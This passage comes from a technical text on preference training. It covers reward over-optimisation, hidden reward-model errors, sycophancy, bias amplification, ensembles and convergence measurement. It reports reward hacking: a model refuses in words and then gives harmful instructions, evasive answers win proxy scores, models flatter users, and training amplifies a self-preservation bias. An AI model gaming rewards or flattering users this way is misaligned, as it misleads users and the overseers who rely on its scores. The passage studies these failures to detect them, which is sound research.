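One experiment grouped preference pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured either response, then ran DPO on each group separately. Training on the group with the weakest initial preferences raised ranking accuracy by 3.33 points and lowered capability by 0.08 points. Training on a group with much stronger preferences raised accuracy by the same amount but lowered capability by 0.84 points. Losses this small may be partly noise, and ranking accuracy is a doubtful measure of quality. Still,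 $F$ requires only a benchmark run for each checkpoint, and it can reveal damage to mathematics or coding that KL divergence measured on chat prompts would miss.

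## When preference scores rise and behaviour does not improve

Preference training can also damage the quality it is meant to improve. A reward model that overrates one response in a thousand does little harm when it scores ordinary text. But when a language model trains on those scores, the overrated responses become common and raise the average score. Over-optimisation means training so far on a proxy reward, such as the reward model's score, that the gold reward, the measure of quality the proxy stands in for, stops rising or starts to fall.

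### The proxy–gold experiment

Studying this mismatch requires a ground-truth score, or gold reward, for every checkpoint, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the response with the higher gold reward in each pair as chosen. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N.

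The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. A larger $\beta$ brings the peak earlier. For best-of-N the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the formula gives:

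| N | KL | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

The best of 22,000 responses then scores hardly higher on the gold reward than the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both raised gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

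Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO increased the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A method can therefore look better on a plot of proxy reward against KL without achieving a higher gold reward at the same KL. PPO also used far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve and to over-optimise, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for another.

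Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, gold reward would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward. A decline requires another cause, such as proxy errors that grow on the unusual responses that optimisation makes common.

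### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO (which moves the implicit reward margin towards a fixed target) and SLiC (which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough), and tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own, and used the win rate in place of a gold reward.

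Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost at once. Of the three methods, IPO was the least affected. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the study is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for any particular formula. The study also used an LLM judge as its gold standard, so the judge's biases affect the curves.

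The usual training statistics did not show where the peak was. For DPO and SLiC, loss and implicit reward accuracy had little relation to win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size.

### How much drift the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$,

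$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose $p$ is 0.01. With 100,000 comparisons the logarithm is 7.6, so a KL above 7.6 cannot raise the ceiling any further, and the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise those figures to 9.9 and 4.5. Ten times the data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula shows how a KL budget should grow with the data but does not supply the budget itself.

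Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to the $\sqrt{\log M}$ result to tell which fits better. Growth is clearly slow, but its square-root form is less certain. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains may come partly from wider coverage. They also did not train a language model or use human preferences.

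### Why a rare error can take over

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive how a proxy's errors affect the optimal model. Let $\delta(y)$ be the proxy reward of a response minus its gold reward, and let $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ be the optimal model under the gold reward. Training on the proxy with the same $\lambda$ then gives

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{gold}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\delta(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{gold}}}\big[e^{\delta/\lambda}\big]}$$

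An error cancels out if it is the same for every response. Otherwise, it is divided by $\lambda$ and exponentiated, so weakening the penalty greatly magnifies its effect.

Adding a third possible answer to the rice question shows the effect. This answer is long and reassuring but never says how many days the rice keeps. The reference model gives this evasive answer once in 1,000 attempts, the good answer 30 per cent of the time and the bad answer otherwise. The proxy scores the good and bad answers correctly, at 1.2 and 0.4, but it scores the evasive answer at 2.0, although that answer's gold reward is 0.

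| $\lambda$ | Factor $e^{2/\lambda}$ | Share of evasive answers | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold reward after training on gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | – | 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1.1% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 14.9% | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 90.8% | 1.93 | 0.11 | 1.20 |

The proxy reward triples while the gold reward rises and then collapses, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Yet the proxy would correctly rank 99.5 per cent of pairs of different answers sampled from the reference model.

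Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with $1/\lambda$. The factor in the formula does grow this way, but the loss has a limit because the gold reward here cannot fall below 0. The direction of the error also matters, because a proxy that overrated the good answer would increase the gold reward. The result describes the optimal model, and they ran no experiments on over-optimisation. PPO, GRPO and DPO fall well short of the optimum, so in practice the collapse may come at a different $\lambda$.

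### Errors that the comparisons cannot reveal

Some proxy errors stay hidden however well the reward model fits its data. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the responses to a prompt fall into two clusters, and labellers compare responses only within each cluster. This can happen when labellers judge step-by-step answers against each other for logic and direct answers against each other for brevity, or when a developer generates helpful answers and refusals in separate batches.

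Because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences, adding 2 to every direct answer and subtracting 2 from every step-by-step answer changes none of its terms:

| Response | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, clear | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Direct, muddled | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Step-by-step, sound | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Step-by-step, flawed | 0.6 | −1.4 |

In both columns, the better response in each cluster leads by 0.8, and the loss on each pair is 0.37. But the sound step-by-step answer scores 0.4 above the clear direct one under the gold reward and 3.6 below it under the proxy. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, training on this proxy makes direct answers about 3,000 times too likely relative to step-by-step ones. The shift of 2 is arbitrary, and a shift of 200 would fit the pairs just as well. Held-out pairs from the same labelling process would not expose the error, because they too compare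 responses within a single cluster.

A real reward model uses the same weights for both clusters, so the offset between their scores is not completely arbitrary, but it depends on how the network generalises. DPO has the same problem, because its loss on pairs within a cluster doesn't determine how often the model should answer directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest collecting the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Preference strengths within a cluster would not determine the offset, because each is still a difference between two scores from the same cluster. Comparisons across clusters would determine it, as would ratings of each response on a common scale.

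### Winning a comparison with an unacceptable response

Even perfect comparisons show only which response is better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a response to a malicious request that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then gives the instructions anyway, which might beat a response that gives them directly. A model that learned this habit could have a 100% win rate on harmful requests while all its responses remained unsafe. The researchers recommend measuring expected reward instead of win rate, but a Bradley–Terry reward has no meaningful zero, so it cannot show whether a response is acceptable. That requires a score with a stated threshold, such as a rubric or an error rate.

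In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used error rates as part of a comparison on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. They trained a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general and safety preferences with four methods: PPO; DPO; KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. They also tested best-of-16 with PPO's reward model. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help when it should have refused, at a sampling temperature of 1.

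| | Same source as training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on prompts like those in training, but on DataAdvisor it gives harmful help 17 times as often. Best-of-16 shows most clearly that the highest-ranked response can still be harmful. On DataAdvisor, the response that the reward model ranked highest of 16 was harmful on about three prompts in four.

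No method scored best on every measure. DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar prompts. DPO was also the most proactive, meaning that it offered useful alternatives when it refused a request, but its answers were long and scored poorly on conciseness. PPO best balanced proactivity and conciseness. A single win rate would combine these differences with weights that depend on the judge's preferences.

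Some of the five scores are more trustworthy than others. The LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4 per cent of safety verdicts, 84.8 per cent for proactivity and 77.6 per cent for factuality, but only 63.2 per cent for conciseness, which had only two possible verdicts. The confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they do not include variation between training runs. The main model is also old, though Janiak and colleagues tested Qwen2 as well.

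They adjusted PPO's penalty to keep KL below 6, because above that the model began to refuse many harmless requests, which is a case of over-optimisation. Tests on harmful prompts alone would have missed the problem, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on them.

### Loss of diversity

A win rate is usually calculated from one response per prompt. A model that answers every request for a story with the same excellent story can therefore score as well as one that writes a different excellent story each time. Measuring diversity requires sampling several responses to the same prompt. Janiak and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt, converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and treated the responses as more diverse when their vectors were less similar.

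By this measure, every preference method except ORPO reduced diversity relative to supervised fine-tuning. The methods differed little on an average of three diversity measures, which also covered word choice and whether one response implies another, so the loss is clear only for one definition of diversity. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1 made every model's responses more varied, so a fair comparison between two methods requires the same temperature.

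Less varied responses are less useful to a user who wants several ideas, and they can also hinder further training. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward.

### Sycophancy

Some harmful behaviour scores well because people like it. A sycophantic model tells users that they are right, whether or not they are. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments published in *Science* the same year. In these experiments, sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The participants still rated the sycophantic models as better and trusted them more. If developers collect preferences from such users, the labels will favour the advice that misled them.

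Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure sycophancy by the endorsement rate. An LLM judge marks whether each response explicitly endorses the user's action, explicitly criticises it or does neither, and the rate is the share of endorsements among the responses that endorse or criticise. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user a little over half the time, while Qwen3-8B did so 82.6 per cent of the time. For statements of intent to do harm, the target rate is zero.

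In one of their baselines, the training statistics revealed little about the model's behaviour. For each advice question, they marked a response as chosen if its verdict matched that of a human answer, and otherwise as rejected. For the harmful statements, they treated criticism as the right verdict. They then ran DPO for three epochs on each dataset.

| | Requests for advice | Harmful intentions |
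|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy in first epoch | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| Preference accuracy in third epoch | 100% | 100% |
| Reward margin in third epoch | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Endorsement rate before training | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Endorsement rate after training | 89.4% | 8.4% |

Both runs look completely successful by accuracy and margin, but only the second reduced sycophancy. Training on the advice data did not help, though it did not clearly make the model worse, since the rise from 82.6 to 89.4 per cent is within the noise. The accuracies were measured on the training pairs, which a model can memorise.

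In PlurPO, the model simulates the other people involved in a situation and judges whether each of them would accept a response. PlurPO pairs a response that everyone accepts, as the chosen one, with a response that anyone vetoes, as the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO, using a fresh set each epoch. On requests for advice, the endorsement rate fell from 83.4 per cent after the first epoch to 70.1 after the second and 45.0 after the third. The human rate was 51 to 53 per cent on other questions from the same dataset.

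The last figure is only slightly below the human rate, with a margin of error of 5.8 points. But the rate was still falling fast, and nothing in the training objective would stop it at the human level. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that further epochs would make the model too critical, which they regard as over-optimisation. They chose the number of epochs and other settings using separate questions for which they knew the human rate, and a developer without such a target would not know when to stop training.

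### Biases that come with good answers

Preference labels also don't record why a response was chosen, so training can amplify a feature that nobody wanted. To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that about half of its responses to prompts containing "can you" were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair.

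The keyword "AI" appeared only in the chosen response in 41.2 per cent of the pairs GPT-4.1 labelled, and only in the rejected response in 0.1 per cent. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, 36.1 per cent against 1.3. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so the imbalance in its labels did not come from a preference for the word itself. The reward model trained on those labels nevertheless learned to favour the word, and scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs.

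Before preference training, 19.4 per cent of the model's responses to a general set of prompts contained the keyword. After PPO or DPO, all of its responses did. Best-of-16 raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. Win rate rose with the bias in every case, so a developer who looked only at win rate would have thought the model was steadily improving. The same procedure with best-of-N amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a desire for self-preservation.

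Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality to bias, and they leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Two of their results suggest that a weaker link is enough for best-of-N to amplify bias. When biased responses were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 still increased their share from 11 to 33 per cent, but it did not increase their share when quality was about equal. In another test, they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, and best-of-N amplified the bias once those pairs made up 5 per cent of the data.

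The biased labels can also affect a model that did not write the responses. When Hahm and colleagues trained an ordinary Qwen3-4B with PPO on a reward model built from these labels, its use of the keyword rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B's use rose less, from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent.

### Held-out reward models and ensembles

One safeguard is to score the trained model with a reward model that was not used in training. This exposes errors specific to the training reward model, such as the inflated score for the evasive rice answer. It works less well when the flaw tends to appear in responses that are otherwise better. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, and all of them scored responses without "AI" higher when the content was similar. But when these reward models were used to select among the tampered model's own responses, the share containing "AI" still rose,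 because those responses were better in other ways. Evaluating with these reward models would therefore have shown an improvement.

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that they make independently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors average to zero across possible reward models, the gap between training on the mean of $n$ of them and training on the gold reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the reward models' errors on the evasive answer are independent, with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 16 models reduces this to 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a typical error then multiplies the answer's odds by $e^5$, or about 150, compared with 485 million for a single model.

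If all the reward models also share an error of 1, averaging does not remove it. That error alone contributes a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, however many models the ensemble contains. Shared errors are likely when developers fine-tune all the reward models from one base model or on the same labels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use shared errors to explain why ensembles in earlier experiments reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Averaging may also leave the two-cluster offset in place, since every reward model learns from the same incomplete comparisons.

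Hahm and colleagues tested three reward-modelling methods designed to resist such problems. WARM averages the weights of several reward models that start from the same network. InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to the preference, and RRM adds artificial pairs to the data to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The table shows their results with PPO.

| Method | Highest share of responses with the keyword | Win rate against the initial model |
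|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM left the bias untouched, as the theory suggests for models that share their data and starting point. The other two limited the bias but gave up much of the improvement in quality. Repeating the process with new preferences collected from the trained model involved a similar trade-off. The bias grew almost as fast as before in the second and third rounds. By the fifth, it was much weaker, but the win rate also rose much less. This is a harsh test, because Hahm and colleagues had trained the model to write poor responses whenever it left out the keyword. The trade-off should be milder where good unbiased responses are common.

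### Behavioural tests and human audit

The share of responses with the keyword, the endorsement rate and the rate of harmful help all revealed failures that preference scores did not show. These tests measure a behaviour directly, but evaluators have to suspect it first. Hahm and colleagues looked for a general warning sign, a prompt whose responses split into two distinct groups with different rewards. Their detector had a false positive rate of 56 per cent, too high for practical use.

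A behavioural test can also mislead once a model is trained to do well on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one model to prefer neutral responses, as judged by the same LLM that measures endorsement. The model then took an explicit position on only 0.6 per cent of the harmful statements, compared with 85.5 per cent for PlurPO's model, so its endorsement rate means almost nothing. A different set of judges found that it often validated the user's feelings and accepted the user's account of the situation. Evaluators can guard against this problem by reporting the number of responses behind a rate and including a second measure that was not used in training.

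Human audits help only if the auditors are asked the right question. When Hahm and colleagues asked labellers which response was better, the labellers favoured the biased ones, as GPT-4.1 did. Auditors can separate a fault from the quality of the rest of the response by checking for that fault specifically, or by comparing two versions that differ only in the suspect feature. For factual claims, they also need a source, because a fluent wrong answer can look convincing.

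Auditors can find common faults by reading a manageable number of responses. If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of responses, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). Faults tied to a particular kind of prompt are harder to find. If that kind makes up 2 per cent of prompts, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six, so auditors need to sample each kind of prompt separately.

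## Convergence: how fast a method reaches its final level

Over-optimisation and amplified biases develop as training continues, so the result of a comparison depends on when each run stopped. Researchers often report training a method until it converged, but "converged" has three meanings, and a run can converge in one sense but not in the others.

Convergence can mean that the loss has stopped falling. In DPO this may never happen on the training data, because the loss on a pair keeps falling towards zero for as long as its implicit reward margin grows. The loss on held-out pairs does reach a minimum, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment most of the reference model's wrong rankings were still uncorrected at that point. In GRPO the loss can't be used to judge convergence, because the advantages in each group add up to zero and the reward part of the loss therefore starts every batch at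 about zero, however good the model has become.

Convergence can also mean that the model has approached the optimum of its objective. For the two rice answers with $\lambda$ at 0.5, a model at that optimum gives the good answer 68 per cent of the time, and more training on the same objective cannot improve on it. The optimum also depends on the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers fit the reward model to responses from the supervised model, then keep using it after training has changed the responses. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, RLHF may miss the best model even with unlimited labels and training. They retrain the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current model is more likely to write than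 the supervised model. If the current model is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets six times the weight.

Finally, convergence can mean that quality on held-out prompts has stopped improving. A developer choosing a method needs to know when this happens, which can be long before the loss levels off. The plateau can also be temporary, since further training on a proxy reward can lower quality again.

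### Steps, samples or GPU-hours

A learning curve plots a score against the amount of training, and which of two methods looks faster can depend on the unit on the horizontal axis. Suppose offline DPO trains on 64,000 existing preference pairs, while online DPO generates two new responses to each prompt and uses a reward model to label them. Both use 128 pairs per step, and each update takes 0.02 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Generating a batch of responses takes four times as many GPU-hours as training on it. This ratio comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used 64 of 80 processors to generate responses and 16 to train. The table shows what each method needs to reach a win rate of 60 per cent in this invented example.

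| Axis | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 400 | Online |
| Epochs (passes over the prompts) | 2 | 0.8 | Online |
| Distinct preference pairs | 64,000 | 51,200 | Online |
| Responses generated during training | 0 | 102,400 | Offline |
| GPU-hours | 20 | 40 | Offline |
| KL from the reference model | 10 | 6 | Online |

Online DPO needs fewer than half as many steps as offline DPO but twice the compute. If the developer has to generate the offline dataset first, its 128,000 responses add 40 GPU-hours to the offline total, and online DPO needs less compute overall. The four-to-one ratio comes from long mathematical reasoning. Chat answers are shorter, so generation may take a smaller share of the time.

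GPU-hours are the closest of these units to money, but they depend on the processor and software as well as the method. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of scheduling generation and training. Streaming finished responses straight to the trainer reached a similar final score with much less compute, largely because processors spent less time idle. Two laboratories could therefore run the same algorithm for the same number of steps and publish different curves. KL, by contrast, measures drift rather than time or compute, so a method that takes a week to reach a KL of 6 looks no slower than one that takes an hour.

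### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues separate how high a method can go from how quickly it gets there. They describe the score after $C$ GPU-hours with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The run starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling, $A$. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. The steepness $B$ determines how abruptly the run improves. Reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute as reaching 10 per cent, which is 81 times when $B$ is 1 and nine times when $B$ is 2.

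As an example, two hypothetical methods both start at 0.30 and have a $B$ of 1. Method 1 has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours, while Method 2 has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,500 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.382 | 0.425 |
| 4,000 | 0.450 | 0.482 |
| 11,000 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 30,000 | 0.565 | 0.538 |
| 100,000 | 0.588 | 0.546 |

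The curves cross where $0.30/(C+4000)$ equals $0.25/(C+1500)$, which gives 11,000 GPU-hours. Method 2 leads below that amount of compute and method 1 leads above it. Someone with 4,000 GPU-hours would be right to choose method 2 but wrong to recommend it to a laboratory with 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues observed such crossings. Raising the limit on response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moved the fitted midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, but increased the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Runs with larger batches also learned more slowly at first but finished higher.

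### Thresholds, areas and best checkpoints

Several simpler measures reduce a learning curve to one number. Time to threshold is the least training at which the score reaches a chosen target $q$:

$$T(q) = \min\{C : R(C) \ge q\}$$

For the two invented methods, it gives the following results in GPU-hours.

| Target | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.54 | 16,000 | 36,000 |
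| 0.56 | 26,000 | never |
| 90% of the method's own total gain | 36,000 | 13,500 |

The last row is misleading. By that measure method 2 converges almost three times as fast, but its final level is lower. Its 90 per cent mark is a score of 0.525, which method 1 reaches after 12,000 GPU-hours, sooner than method 2 does. A fixed target is fairer, as long as evaluators choose it before seeing the curves. On a noisy curve the first score above the target may be luck, so requiring two or three consecutive checkpoints above it is safer.

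The area under the learning curve, divided by the budget $K$, is the average score during training:

$$\bar R(K) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K R(C)\,dC$$

At 11,000 GPU-hours, where the two methods tie, their averages are 0.456 for method 1 and 0.478 for method 2. Method 2 keeps the higher average until about 27,000 GPU-hours, long after it has fallen behind, because the area still includes its early lead. Counting that lead is reasonable if the developer might have to stop training at any moment, but wrong if only the final model will be released. A logarithmic axis, which many plots use, gives the early part of training even more weight.

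A third choice is to report the best checkpoint and the compute needed to reach it, but this hides what happens afterwards. *ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write search programs for shopping and email queries, a task whose results can be checked. On the shopping queries, GRPO ranked the right item first 80.9 per cent of the time at its peak, and DAPO, a variant with asymmetric clipping, did so 80.8 per cent of the time. DAPO's score then held steady, while GRPO's oscillated, so using GRPO meant having to pick a good checkpoint. *ProRetrieval* recommends DAPO for this reason, but it did not repeat the runs with other seeds, so the difference may not be typical of the two methods.

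### Fitting the sigmoid to real runs

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve mainly to an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems with checkable answers. The procedure had four steps:

1. Every 100 training steps, have the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and record the share of correct answers.
2. Drop roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one epoch, when the score climbs quickly and does not yet follow the curve.
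3. Try every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined with 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each combination, find the $B$ that fits best.
4. Keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

They trained one recipe three times to see how much the fit varied. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 between runs, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. Three runs are few for estimating a margin of error, and a less stable recipe could vary more.

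The strongest evidence for the method is a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same range, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When Khatri and colleagues left the first 5,000 GPU-hours out of the fit instead of the first 1,500, the power law's predicted ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

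They used this tool to sort design choices into those that raise the ceiling and those that only save compute. Different ways of normalising advantages gave similar results. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup. But removing this fix from their final recipe left the ceiling within the margin of error, as did reversing any other single choice. Whether a component affects the ceiling therefore depends on what else is in the recipe.

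Steepness ($B$) is harder to compare, because a curve with a slightly higher ceiling ($A$) and a lower $B$ can fit the same data about equally well. Khatri and colleagues compare $B$ only between methods with similar ceilings, after refitting all their curves with a shared ceiling. Their preferred loss then had a $B$ of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for DAPO's loss.

All this evidence comes from mathematics and, to a lesser extent, code, where the same program computes the training reward and the held-out score. In preference training, the reward model and the final judge can disagree.

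### Extrapolating a curve, and scores that fall

A curve can fit the data closely and still give a bad forecast. Method 1 scores 0.40 at 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.45 at 4,000 and 0.50 at 8,000. A log-linear curve, which adds a fixed amount for every doubling of compute, fits those three points perfectly but has no ceiling.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
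| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this problem with real models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus some code, and fitted log-linear and sigmoid curves to the first 200 steps. Both curves explained more than 99 per cent of the variance on average. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were reliable in both runs, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. A fitted ceiling is therefore not very reliable until the run has visibly begun to level off towards it.

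Neither curve can describe a score that rises and then falls. When $A$ is above $R_0$ and $B$ is positive, more compute always shrinks $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, so the sigmoid always rises. Suppose a run scores 0.40, 0.48, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.44 at successive checkpoints. The best-fitting curve that never falls would level off at about 0.48, the average of the last three scores. It would understate the peak and overstate the final score by about four points each, and its ceiling would look like stable convergence. Fitting only the first three checkpoints is no better, because the curve then predicts gains that don't occur.

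This happened to some of the recipes Khatri and colleagues compared. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its responses exceeded the length limit. At their usual batch size, runs in which 10 to 15 per cent of responses hit the limit typically got worse and did not recover without intervention. For such a recipe, $A$ is a level the run might have approached had it stayed stable, so the peak and final scores should appear next to it.

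### How fast DPO converges in theory

For DPO there are also mathematical results on speed. They concern the distance to the optimum of the objective. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, define the error on two responses $y$ and $y'$ as the true reward gap minus the gap implied by the model:

$$\delta = r(y) - r(y') - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right)$$

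At the optimum, $\delta$ is zero for every pair. For the two rice answers it starts at 0.8, because the untrained model implies no gap. If training reduced $\delta$ to 0.12, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the model would give the good answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent at the optimum.

Convergence speed depends on the sampler, the rule that decides which responses training compares. If the sampler picks all responses equally often, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. This is called linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. Shi and colleagues designed two mixed samplers, Mix-P and Mix-R, that converge quadratically, so each update roughly squares the error. Their bounds are $0.611^{2^T-1}$ for Mix-P and $0.5^{2^T-1}$ for Mix-R.

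| Updates | Uniform sampler | Mix-P | Mix-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |

The uniform sampler's bound takes 14 updates to fall below 0.001. This bound is an upper limit, so uniform sampling could in principle converge faster. But Shi and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which it cannot do better than linear convergence.

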